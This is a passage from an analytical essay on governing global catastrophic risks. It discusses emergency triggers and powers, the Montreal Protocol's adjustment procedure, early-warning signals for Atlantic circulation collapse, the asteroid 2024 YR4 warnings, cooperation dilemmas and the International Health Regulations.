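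Acting quickly also does harm when the alarm is false. Suppose a warning has a 10% chance of being real, and officials will know for certain in 15 days. If the threat is real, its harm doubles every three days, and acting at once would hold it at its present level of 1 unit. Waiting would let it reach 32 units, which adds an expected 0.1 × (32 − 1) = 3.1 units of harm. Waiting also has a 90% chance of avoiding needless action, so it is worthwhile only if needless action would do more than 3.1 / 0.9, or about 3.4, units of harm. If certainty will take 30 days, this threshold rises to about 114 units, so a longer wait for proof justifies risking more harm from needless action.

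In 1976, US officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic and ran an expensive campaign that vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread. The vaccine was linked to about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated. Neustadt and Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government, didn't object to preparing, but they criticised officials for treating the decisions to make the vaccine and to use it as one, with no point in between to reconsider.

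Governance also requires *triggers*, observations agreed in advance that set off a specified action. Someone needs *delegated authority* to take that action without first going back to a parliament or an assembly of states. Each measure also needs a *review date*.

US stock exchanges combine all three. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, the exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. Nobody has to call a meeting, and trading restarts by default. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020. Day recommends similar brakes for global risks, and ways to isolate a failing part of a system before the failure spreads.

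Even a good trigger can backfire when people anticipate it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. Once prices began to drop, traders rushed to sell before the market closed, which hastened the closure. Regulators suspended the rule within a week. This small example of reflexivity shows why the power to revise a trigger matters as much as the trigger itself.

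### A treaty that can tighten itself

International law is usually bad at all of this. A state is bound only by what it has ratified, so each improvement to a treaty can take years and leave some countries out. The main exception among environmental treaties is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

Its negotiators worked under real uncertainty. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but nobody had yet proved what caused it. The states agreed on a modest first step, a 50% cut in the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from mid-1998, and built in a way to change it:

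1. At least every four years, the parties review the controls using reports from expert panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics.
2. Any party can then propose an *adjustment*, which changes the amount or timing of cuts for a chemical already on the treaty's lists. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the parties meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
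4. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary notifies them. No state has to ratify it.

Adding a new chemical still requires an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties adopted both an adjustment and an amendment at their London meeting in June 1990. The adjustment came into force in March 1991, a little over eight months later, and the amendment in August 1992, after more than two years.

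The controls on CFCs in industrialised countries tightened quickly:

| Meeting | Rule for the main CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% cut from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 |

Developing countries had more time and phased out CFCs by 2010. In 2007 the parties used another adjustment to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs. The 2022 scientific assessment for the protocol found that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. If current policies stayed in place, its scientists expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

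The procedure was only part of why the Montreal Protocol succeeded. A few large companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes became available, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. Kreienkamp and Pegram also count ozone depletion as a success for old-style governance of a problem that states could isolate. But the original 50% cut would have been far too weak, and the parties could strengthen it quickly because they had agreed beforehand to be bound by later decisions. Because revision was built into the mandate, nobody had to predict in 1987 what the final rules would be.

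It is a more limited example of speed. Eight months is fast for a treaty, but a harm that doubles every three days would double about 80 times in that period. States may also be unwilling to agree in advance to accept majority decisions where their security is at stake.

### The UN Emergency Platform

The United Nations has tried to design a faster way to respond to crises, called the Emergency Platform. Kosolapova traces the idea to *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report by Secretary-General António Guterres, who wanted a large enough crisis of any type to trigger the platform automatically.

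The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) sets out the details of the Secretary-General's proposed Emergency Platform. The Platform would be a set of protocols, rather than a permanent body, for bringing together governments, UN agencies, lenders such as the World Bank, companies and outside experts when a shock affected many countries and several sectors at once. UN agencies would agree in advance on a list of staff to lend, so that work could start immediately. Participants would make commitments and be accountable for them, but the Secretary-General could not give orders to states.

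The General Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene the Platform "automatically". In practice the trigger was no longer automatic, because he would decide after consulting the Assembly's president and others. He would consider the crisis's severity, reach and complexity, and whether existing bodies could cope. None of these factors was quantified. The Platform would run for a finite period, which he could extend for as long as necessary, and he would report regularly to the Assembly.

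In February 2024, Day noted that states found even this proposal contentious, although it was quite feasible. That September, they adopted the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), whose Action 54, on complex global shocks, does not include an Emergency Platform. States asked the Secretary-General only to "consider approaches" to a stronger response, within his existing authorities and in consultation with them. They also specified that an armed conflict is not by itself a complex global shock.

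The follow-up was mostly preparatory. According to the United Nations' progress page *Action 54(a)*, officials set up an internal task team and wrote a short paper mapping existing mechanisms, both due in the first half of 2025. They planned to consult member states in the last quarter of that year. *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reviewed progress on the Pact but tracked Action 54 only through funding. It reported that total humanitarian funding fell 26%, from $37.13 billion in 2024 to $27.60 billion in 2025, against a stated need of $45.48 billion. Grants from the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks, grew from $547 million to $885 million.

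Narrower schemes have done better. Global Issues' *New platform aims to get money moving before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that UN agencies launched a joint platform at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. They aim to secure access to more than $3 billion in risk financing by 2030 to protect 75 million people from climate shocks and natural hazards. The platform covers familiar kinds of disaster and requires much less trust from states than a standing authority over unspecified crises would.

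### Powers that outlast the emergency

Some opponents of the Platform feared what it might become. In *Summit of the Future Adopts Agreements to Transform Global Governance*, the advocacy group C-Fam described Guterres as having asked countries for emergency powers and warned that the Pact still allowed for them. This overstates a proposal to convene meetings. But the general worry is well founded, because a body that can act quickly on a catastrophic risk needs real authority, and governments have often abused such authority or failed to give it up.

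The worst case of prolonged emergency rule is the decree that suspended civil liberties in Germany after the Reichstag fire of February 1933, which remained in force until 1945. Egypt was under a state of emergency from 1981 to 2012. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree without an end date. It withdrew that power in June, but in May 2022 the government declared a new emergency, citing the war in Ukraine.

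Broader evidence supports this. In a study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, Lührmann and Rooney (2021) found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This may be partly because democracies already in trouble declare more emergencies. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in natural disasters of similar severity. They hadn't expected this, and their preferred explanation is that some governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. If they are right, emergency powers may fail even to protect people in emergencies, which is the reason for granting them.

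Day adds a reason to distrust small groups with special powers. He argues that diverse groups solve problems better than small groups of experts, and that a handful of people made many of the most dangerous decisions in recent history. He overstates the research on diverse groups when he calls it clear, because one of the main studies he cites, by Hong and Page, rests on a disputed mathematical model. But his argument would still allow an official to act on the first day and a wider body to decide whether the action continues.

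Much depends on what happens if that wider body does nothing. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can renew an emergency each year with a notice. Congress is supposed to consider ending each emergency every six months, but for decades it almost never did. If the president objects, Congress needs enough votes to override a veto. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

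Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for no more than three months at a time. The first extension requires a majority of the members, and any later one requires 60%. The courts can rule on whether the emergency is valid. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed going further by raising the required majority over time to 80%, so that a minority could eventually end an emergency that the government wanted to keep.

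A similar rule would have improved the Emergency Platform. Guterres proposed that the Secretary-General start, run and extend it, reporting to the General Assembly but not needing its approval. With such a rule, the Secretary-General could still have convened the Platform within hours, but the Assembly would have voted on any extension. This would not have slowed the response, since the vote would come only after it had begun.

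## What must be monitored, and who must act on it?

A trigger works only if somebody measures the right thing and somebody is ready to act on the result. Fisher and Sandberg combine these two jobs in their third condition, integrated monitoring and action. They draw on Ashby's law to argue that a wide choice of responses is little use to a regulator who can't tell which one the situation needs. In a pandemic, for example, health workers who trace every contact of an infected person can stop the disease by isolating only those people. The disease spreads anyway if nobody acts on the tracing, and officials who isolate people without tracing have to isolate nearly everyone.

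Nobody can monitor everything in a complex system, so Fisher and Sandberg call for monitoring only the key features that can guide action. Some of these are causes, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Others describe the network, such as the links between banks. Regulators might have avoided the worst of the 2008 crisis by monitoring those links. The most tempting features to monitor are signs that a system is close to a tipping point, a threshold past which a small further change moves it into a different state.

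### Critical slowing down

Near some tipping points, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Scientists call this *critical slowing down*, and a simple model shows how they might detect it:

*x(t + 1) = φ x(t) + noise*

Here x(t) is the system's distance from its normal state at time t, and φ is the share of that distance left one step later. The noise is a new random shock at each step, with variance σ². The system recovers half the distance in each step if φ is 0.5, but only 1% if φ is 0.99.

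Each shock is independent of what came before, so the variance at any step is φ² times the variance at the previous step, plus σ². Once the system has settled into a steady pattern, the variance is the same at both steps. Calling it V:

*V = φ²V + σ², so V = σ² / (1 − φ²)*

| φ | Variance, as a multiple of σ² | Steps for a disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 69 |

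As φ approaches 1, the same shocks produce much larger swings, and successive measurements become more alike. In this model, the correlation between one measurement and the next, called *autocorrelation*, equals φ. Analysts therefore look for rising variance and rising autocorrelation in a long record.

Variance and autocorrelation can both rise even when φ has not. If φ stays at 0.5 but the variance of the shocks quadruples, the system's variance rises to 5.3 times the original σ², almost exactly as if φ had risen to 0.9. Checking autocorrelation would reveal this mistake, because it would stay at 0.5. But autocorrelation can also rise while φ stays the same, if successive shocks become more alike.

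### Tipping points that give no warning

Critical slowing down happens when conditions change gradually and a system's recovery weakens until its normal state disappears. This is *bifurcation tipping*. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, also describes two other routes:

- *Noise-induced tipping*: a large shock, or an unlucky run of small ones, pushes the system into a new state while its recovery is still normal.
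- *Rate-induced tipping*: conditions change faster than the system can follow, though it might have survived the same change at a slower pace.

Noise-induced tipping can occur without any slowing down beforehand, so it may give no warning. It is uncertain whether the usual indicators work for rate-induced tipping.

Even in bifurcation tipping, the warning signs can appear too late. Lohmann simulated a simple system under rapidly changing conditions, and its variance and autocorrelation rose sharply only long after it had passed its critical threshold. He also points out that a system's slowing recovery from disturbances may not show up in the quantity scientists measure.

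Fisher and Sandberg accept that some shifts come with no warning, and they think integrated monitoring and action matter most in those cases. This makes sense if monitoring includes noticing quickly that a shift has begun, since even a very good observer won't foresee every shift.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The hardest recent test of these methods concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm water north and returns cold, dense water south deep below the surface. A collapse would cool northern Europe and shift rainfall patterns around the world.

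Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, made the boldest case that a warning is already visible. Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. They subtracted twice the global average warming to remove the part of the trend unrelated to the circulation. Variance and autocorrelation rose above their earlier range around 1970 and stayed there. They fitted a model of bifurcation tipping to the record and estimated that the circulation would tip in 2065, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109.

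The estimate is fragile. Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* reported a range of 2025 to 2095 in 2023. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen later found two errors in their code, which they disclosed in an updated archive (2024), and the journal published an *Author Correction* (2025). The estimate is even more sensitive to their choice of how much global warming to subtract. Subtracting it once instead of twice moves the central estimate from 2065 to 2123.

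Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the method on simulated data from a system that could not tip. The method gave a tipping date every time, because it assumes that a tipping point exists. They also applied such methods to different temperature records and different stand-ins for the Atlantic circulation. TerraDaily reported that the resulting dates ran from 2050 to 8065.

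Other researchers have looked for better signals. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (2024) replaced general statistics with a measure of the fresh water that the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern edge, which is tied to the suspected mechanism. *Recent and early 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* (2025) used records from the shells of long-lived clams and found signs of instability in two periods. The shell records go back further than instrumental ones, but the first period of instability did not end in a collapse of the overturning circulation.

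*Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (2014) reported that, in one climate model, the statistical signals became significant after about 550 years of data, 250 years before the collapse. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) compared 50,000 simulated records that tipped with 50,000 that did not. The standard indicators were no better than chance at predicting tipping 200 years ahead, and the two groups looked alike until shortly before the tipping point.

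In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss the Atlantic Ocean circulation. They broadly agreed that it will weaken as the planet warms, but that statistical early warnings are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. They disagreed about whether the circulation has already weakened and whether realistic warming could make it tip (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*).

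The circulation may still be at risk. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, report that the deep circulation shut down in every current-generation model run to 2300 under the highest emissions, and in at least one model under every emissions scenario. They consider whether these models are too unstable, but don't claim that this is likely. Direct measurements can't settle the question yet, because detecting a long-term trend probably takes 30 to 70 years of continuous data.

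The case for cutting emissions therefore rests on the physics and the size of the possible harm, and governments shouldn't wait for a statistical signal to confirm it. Monitoring causes may be more useful than monitoring symptoms. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026) describes work by Utrecht University researchers, who found that the speed of warming may determine whether the circulation survives. Scientists can measure that speed now, and governments can influence it.

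### The prosecutor's fallacy

If most lakes, fisheries and climates known to have tipped showed a warning signal first, it does not follow that a system showing the signal will probably tip, because these records leave out systems that showed the signal and did not tip. Lawyers call this mistaken inference the *prosecutor's fallacy*, after the argument that a defendant must be guilty because few innocent people would match the evidence.

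Imagine 1,000 systems, of which 5% will tip. The signal appears in 80% of those that tip and in 20% of the rest:

| | Signal | No signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will tip | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Won't tip | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Of the 230 systems with the signal, 40 will tip, or about 17%. The signal is still informative, because it raises the chance of tipping from 5% to about 17%, while its absence lowers the chance to about 1.3%. A 17% chance of disaster can justify a lot of preparation, but officials who predicted disaster whenever the signal appeared would usually be wrong.

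A second signal would help. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, a system showing both would have about a 46% chance of tipping. Variance and autocorrelation aren't independent, because analysts usually calculate them from the same record and the same change in φ raises both. Lohmann recommends looking for agreement between observations, theory and realistic models, which comes closer to independent evidence.

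Fisher and Sandberg take their warning about this fallacy from the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings, who found a further problem in 2012. They simulated systems that could tip only by chance, then examined just the ones that tipped. The usual statistics gave false warnings more often in this group, because a run of bad luck large enough to tip a system also tends to look like slowing down.

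For the climate, nobody knows the numbers that belong in the table, because no one has watched a large part of it tip under human-made warming, let alone seen this happen often enough to calculate a rate of false alarms. Lohmann also notes that these signals were appealing because they needed no detailed model of the system, but without one, scientists can't tell whether a signal points to a total collapse or a minor rearrangement.

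### When people respond to the measurement

Unlike ocean currents, people can change their behaviour in response to what is measured. According to *Goodhart's law*, an indicator tends to stop being a good indicator once it becomes a target. In April 2020 the British government promised 100,000 COVID-19 tests a day by the end of the month. It announced that it had passed the target, but its total included about 40,000 test kits that had been mailed but not necessarily used. This made the total a worse guide to how much testing was taking place.

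Fisher and Sandberg's own example, the algorithm that adjusted British exam grades in 2020, is weaker because the exams had been cancelled and pupils had no chance to change their behaviour in response. But their general point applies to any monitoring that depends on people reporting honestly. If a country expects travel bans when it reports an outbreak, its officials have a reason to look less hard for outbreaks. Using several indicators reduces the problem, as does giving the measuring to people who aren't judged on the results.

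A deeper worry is that monitoring may never settle on an accurate forecast, because each forecast changes what people do and each correction changes their behaviour again. Fisher and Sandberg reply that engineers already handle a similar problem with *adaptive control*, in which a controller keeps updating its model of a system while steering it and allows for the effects of its own predictions. Such controllers work because they are designed to reach a good approximation instead of perfection.

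A made-up example shows when this reply succeeds. Suppose an epidemic would cause 1,000 cases if people heard no forecast, and each forecast case makes people careful enough to prevent half a case:

*actual cases = 1,000 − 0.5 × forecast cases*

Suppose 1,000 cases would occur without a forecast, and each forecast case prevents half a case. A forecast of 1,000 then leads to 500 cases. If the forecaster uses each result as the next forecast, the following results are 750, 625 and 688. They settle at 667, where the forecast is correct even though people react to it. But if each forecast case prevented 1.5 cases, a forecaster who started at 500 would get 250, then 625, then 63, and the errors would keep growing.

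So approximation works if people's reactions are moderate and fairly steady. Fisher and Sandberg admit that the problem is hard. It is harder than most engineering problems because people can change how they react once they work out what the forecaster is doing, as the Chinese traders did when they rushed to sell before the market closed.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroid warning avoids most of these difficulties, since an asteroid follows the same orbit whatever anyone predicts. It is therefore a good place to see how an institution can join monitoring to action. The arrangement has four steps:

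1. Telescopes around the world look for asteroids and send their observations to a shared clearing house, the Minor Planet Center.
2. Three groups, one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency (ESA) and one called NEODyS, use the observations to calculate the chance of an impact.
3. If the chance exceeds 1% and the object is larger than about 10 metres, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues a notification. It goes to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which informs all member states.
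4. The notification also goes to the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies consider how a mission might respond. IFLScience's *Global planetary defense protocols now active following potentially hazardous asteroid discovery* gives the conditions for activating the groups as a size of more than 50 metres and a chance above 1% within 50 years.

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile first reported the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. A month later, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of an impact at 1.3%. It was probably 40 to 90 metres across, and an impact could have caused blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. Damage on that scale would be terrible for a city but far below any threshold for a global catastrophe.

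The estimates then changed quickly. Most come from IAWN, including its *Final Notification* (2025). The 12 February figure is from IFLScience's *An inside look at how humanity is dealing with the threat*, and the 19 and 20 February figures are from Sky at Night Magazine.

| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% |
| 29 January | 1.3% (first notification) |
| 12 February | 2.1% |
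| 18 February | 3.1% (peak) |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

The asteroid's path never changed, even though the danger seemed to grow for three weeks and then vanish. Early observations left a long stretch of space where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact. Suppose that stretch was 80 times as wide as the Earth, with every position equally likely. The chance of a hit would be 1 in 80, or 1.25%. If better observations shrank the stretch to 32 Earth widths and the Earth was still inside it, the chance would rise to 1 in 32, or 3.1%. Once further observations left the Earth outside the stretch, the chance would fall almost to zero.

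This pattern is normal. The estimated chance that the asteroid Apophis would hit Earth reached 2.7% in 2004 before further observations ruled out the impact. Scientific American quoted IAWN's manager, Timothy Spahr, as saying that "nobody really reacts to the day-to-day changes". The rise was still meaningful, because about one in 32 asteroids with a 3.1% chance of impact would be expected to hit.

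In its first notification, IAWN explained that the chance of impact could rise to "a couple tens of percent" by the time the asteroid faded from view in April, but would more likely fall back below 1%. According to the record of IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee*, the network then agreed to notify again if the chance passed 10%. The chance fell below 1% instead, and after watching briefly to make sure, IAWN issued its final notification on 24 February.

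Astronomers continued to track the asteroid because it might still hit the Moon. In March 2026, IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026) reported that observations from the James Webb Space Telescope had reduced that chance to zero as well.

Monitoring worked in this case, and NASA (2025) noted that astronomers in past decades would have missed such an object or lost track of it. The ability to act is much less certain. NASA changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, but the planning group can only advise, and no treaty obliges any country to launch a mission. Rhodes and Kemp count asteroid impacts among the areas where international law has more gaps than effective policy. A failed deflection might move the impact from one country to another, and states have not agreed who would be responsible for the damage.

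### Data, owners and thresholds

The asteroid system suggests three requirements for monitoring other catastrophic risks.

*Data access.* Observatories in many countries share their measurements, so several groups can check the same calculation. Disease surveillance is weaker because the World Health Organization can't force states to share what they know. For the Atlantic, the main problem is keeping the instruments running long enough to detect a change, and MacGilchrist and colleagues call for an observing system that countries can afford to maintain for that long.

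Each signal needs a body responsible for reporting it. IAWN is responsible for telling governments when an asteroid passes the threshold and when the danger has gone. No comparable body is responsible for declaring that the Atlantic circulation has reached a dangerous state, so officials have to decide for themselves which of the research groups' conflicting estimates to believe. Such a body could report regularly on how confident scientists are and what has changed, though it would not resolve their disagreement.

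*Each threshold needs an action tied to it.* A low threshold should lead to a modest action. At 1%, IAWN informed governments but asked nobody to evacuate. Meanwhile, astronomers made more observations, which were enough to end the alarm. If a signal means a 17% chance of disaster, as in the made-up example, extra measurements and emergency planning are easy to justify, but drastic steps need stronger evidence or a much larger possible harm.

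For the Atlantic, one possible such threshold is the depth to which surface water mixes in winter. In the models that Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks describe, this mixing collapses several decades before the deep circulation shuts down. The collapse might come too late to prevent the shutdown, but it could give farmers and energy planners in Europe time to prepare. Mixing in the Labrador Sea, between Canada and Greenland, weakened and at times stopped between 2021 and 2023. Scientists recorded the change and linked it to the weather and an influx of fresh water, but governments had not agreed on how long such a stoppage would have to last before they would act.

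## How much cooperation between countries is needed?

No government could protect the Atlantic circulation alone, because the emissions that threaten it come from every country. Fisher and Sandberg's fourth condition, cooperation and coordination, covers this kind of dependence. Fisher and Sandberg think it hardly needs arguing for. Their main reason is that governance can't generally be fast or flexible without it. They want it among individuals and groups as well as states, and they give it three main tasks:

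- *Changing the system to meet a goal*, for example by cutting greenhouse gas emissions.
- *Reducing uncertainty*, both in practice, through insurance and government guarantees, and in how communities perceive a risk.
- *Steering away from tipping points*, for example by getting a disease's reproduction number below 1, so that each infected person infects fewer than one other on average.

These tasks require widely varying amounts of cooperation. In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorted global problems by whose efforts determine the outcome. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody. Eradicating smallpox required success in every country that had it, since a single surviving outbreak could have reinfected the rest. Climate change depends on total emissions, so a few large emitters matter far more than dozens of small ones.

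Acting alone can also protect one country without solving the global problem. Taiwan, which is not a member of the World Health Organization (WHO), began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and had very few COVID-19 deaths in 2020, but this didn't prevent the pandemic. The fourth condition is plausible for most global risks, but it doesn't specify how many countries have to take part, or which ones.

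### Coordination and cooperation

Game theorists distinguish between cooperation and coordination, which Fisher and Sandberg treat as a pair. In a *coordination problem*, the parties share a goal and only need to match their choices. In a *cooperation problem*, each party gains by defecting, or leaving the effort to the others.

Suppose two countries must choose a format for outbreak reports. Each gets a benefit of 2 if they choose the same format and 0 if they don't. They need to meet to agree on a format, but they don't need enforcement, because neither gains by switching afterward.

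Whether to report at all is harder. Suppose each honest report is worth 2 to both countries, because both can prepare, but costs the reporting country 3 in lost trade and travel:

| | B reports | B hides |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| A hides | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

In this *prisoner's dilemma*, A and B are each better off by 1 if they hide their own outbreak, whatever the other does. Both therefore hide and get 0, although both would get 1 if they reported.

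Reporting a threat can harm the country that reports it. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19. Within days many countries had banned travel from southern Africa, even though the variant was already in Europe.

Repeated interaction can give countries a reason to report outbreaks honestly. Suppose two countries each report until the other hides an outbreak, and then never report again. Hiding gains a country 2 once and nothing afterwards, while honesty gains it 1 in every round. If the chance of another round is always p, honesty gains an expected total of 1/(1 − p), which is at least 2 when p is at least 50%. This reasoning is encouraging for ordinary outbreaks, which recur, but it doesn't apply to a catastrophe that happens once.

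Changing the payoffs also works. If each country left a deposit of 1.5 with a neutral body and got it back only by reporting, a country that hid something would gain 1 but lose 1.5, so both would report. It would be hard to get states to pay the deposit and to let someone else judge whether they have hidden anything.

### The least ambitious programme

Countries that all want to act often disagree about how much to do. The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described the result in a 1980 study of how states managed fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. According to his *law of the least ambitious programme*, joint action goes only as far as the least enthusiastic party will accept.

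Fisher and Sandberg mention the law in one sentence and leave out two important qualifications. Underdal applied it where every significant party has to agree, and where the parties judge a measure on its own merits, with no payments or deals on other subjects.

Imagine five countries with equal emissions. The largest cuts they would accept are 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 5%.

| Arrangement | Cut in total emissions |
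|---|---|
| All five must agree on one figure | 5% |
| The four most willing agree on one figure and the fifth does nothing | 16% |
| A three-fifths majority can bind everyone | 30% |

The group of four does three times as well as the group of five. David Victor, the political scientist whose law Fisher and Sandberg use, argued similarly in 2006 for climate talks among a few important countries. The 16% figure assumes that factories don't move to the fifth country and that the four will act without the fifth. A small group would also be no use against a disease like smallpox.

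Majority voting does best in the table, but countries first have to accept it, and the least enthusiastic country has the most reason to refuse. The parties to the Montreal Protocol accepted majority voting partly because they had a common interest in the ozone layer. The treaty's payments to poorer countries meant that Underdal's law did not apply to it.

### A map of the gaps

Rhodes and Kemp produced the broadest survey of how countries work together on these risks. For each of eight hazards, they mapped the main treaties, organisations and expert networks as a *regime complex*, a group of institutions that deal with the same international issue. They judged what each group covered and missed. They meant the map to be representative rather than complete, and finished it in 2019, before COVID-19.

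| Hazard | What existed | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Voluntary principles, company and expert initiatives | No international law on the development of highly capable systems |
| Asteroid impact | Good detection and warning | Little preparation for an actual impact |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical warfare | Many treaties and agencies | No inspections for biological weapons; weak national capacity to contain outbreaks |
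| Climate change | A UN convention, the Paris Agreement, several funds | No plan for tipping points; weak compliance |
| Solar geoengineering | Non-binding decisions | Almost no binding rules |
| Unknown risks | Scattered foresight work | No established global arrangement |
| Nuclear warfare | Many treaties on prevention | Arsenals that could still cause a nuclear winter; little planning for the aftermath |
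| Supervolcanic eruption | Expert networks | No global body in charge; no standard alert levels |

They also examined two drivers of catastrophe, inequality and ecological collapse. They found no direct international governance of inequality. On ecological collapse, they found that the ozone layer is governed well but nitrogen, phosphorus and fresh water are neglected.

*Necessary Conditions for a Safe Governance Space for Global Catastrophic Risks* finds that governance is fragmented, with different members and mandates for each problem. It also finds that treaties usually lack strong means of enforcement and that no central body has the power to foresee catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them.

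Fragmentation is largely a failure of coordination, so a shared office or a common plan could reduce it. Weak enforcement is a failure of cooperation, and a new coordinating office would not make a reluctant state give anything up.

The number of institutions is also a poor measure of success. Arrangements for asteroids are among the least extensive in the survey, but they worked well for 2024 YR4. Rhodes and Kemp cite a database of 1,300 multilateral environmental agreements, yet *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* reports that humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. Rockström and colleagues counted three crossed in 2009, though scientists can now measure more of the boundaries.

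Later reports describe a similar situation. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster risk office, found that most governance still addresses one hazard at a time. They noted that New START was the only arms control treaty left between the United States and Russia, and that its terms allowed no extension beyond February 2026. Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape (2026), in *A system under stress*, blame political gridlock, weak enforcement and chronic underfunding.

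The three reports agree that governance is fragmented, but they aren't independent of each other. Mineur and her co-authors work for the Global Challenges Foundation, which commissioned the Rhodes and Kemp survey. Sundaram and Mani work at the Cambridge centre that produced the survey, and they cite it for several of their main findings. The evidence of fragmentation is still strong, because anyone can check most of the claims about missing treaties and inspectors.

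### What WHO could not find out

Pandemics are a good test of the fourth condition because countries already have binding rules for them. The main ones are the International Health Regulations, which have 196 parties, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). They work like this:

1. A government that detects a worrying event considers four questions. Is the effect on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?
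2. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours.
3. If WHO hears about an outbreak from another source, it can ask the government to verify the report. The government owes it a first reply within 24 hours.
4. WHO's Director-General takes advice from an emergency committee and decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. He can then recommend measures, but governments don't have to follow them.

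A government that stays silent faces no penalty, and WHO can't send inspectors without its consent.

COVID-19 exposed this weakness. On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority. It asked China for information on 1 January and got a reply on 3 January, after the deadline. The Associated Press later reported that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before officials released it. It also reported that WHO staff complained in private about missing data while WHO praised China in public. WHO had few other ways to keep the information coming. In June 2025, its advisory group on the origins of the virus said that China still had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences that WHO had requested.

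Better information would not have been enough. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments did little for the next month. The independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO called February a lost month. Sundaram and Mani add that countries then acted more or less independently, and that many had only partly applied the Regulations or had deliberately ignored them.

### The amended Regulations

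The United States started the reform of the Regulations in January 2022 with a broad package of proposals. Countries then submitted more than 300 amendments, and in June 2024 they adopted a final set by consensus. It took effect on 19 September 2025.

The amendments create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for the most dangerous outbreaks (New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025). Each country must also set up or designate a national authority for the Regulations, which University of Ottawa's *Global health law evolves* calls the most important change. A clear national contact should speed up communication between willing governments, but it won't help when a government wants to hide an outbreak, because WHO still can't compel it to answer.

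Their legal form is more promising. Amendments to the Regulations bind every party that doesn't reject them by a deadline, so they can take effect without each parliament ratifying them. Countries can opt out or enter reservations, as Munoz Tellez (2025) of the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, points out. This avoids the least ambitious programme, because a reluctant country can opt out instead of limiting what the others agree to.

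In July 2025, the United States opted out by formally rejecting the amendments that had grown out of its own initiative. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a statement from its health department (HHS), claimed that the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns. This is false, because WHO's emergency recommendations are by definition not binding. In January 2025, the United States had also given a year's notice that it was leaving WHO.

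### The Pandemic Agreement

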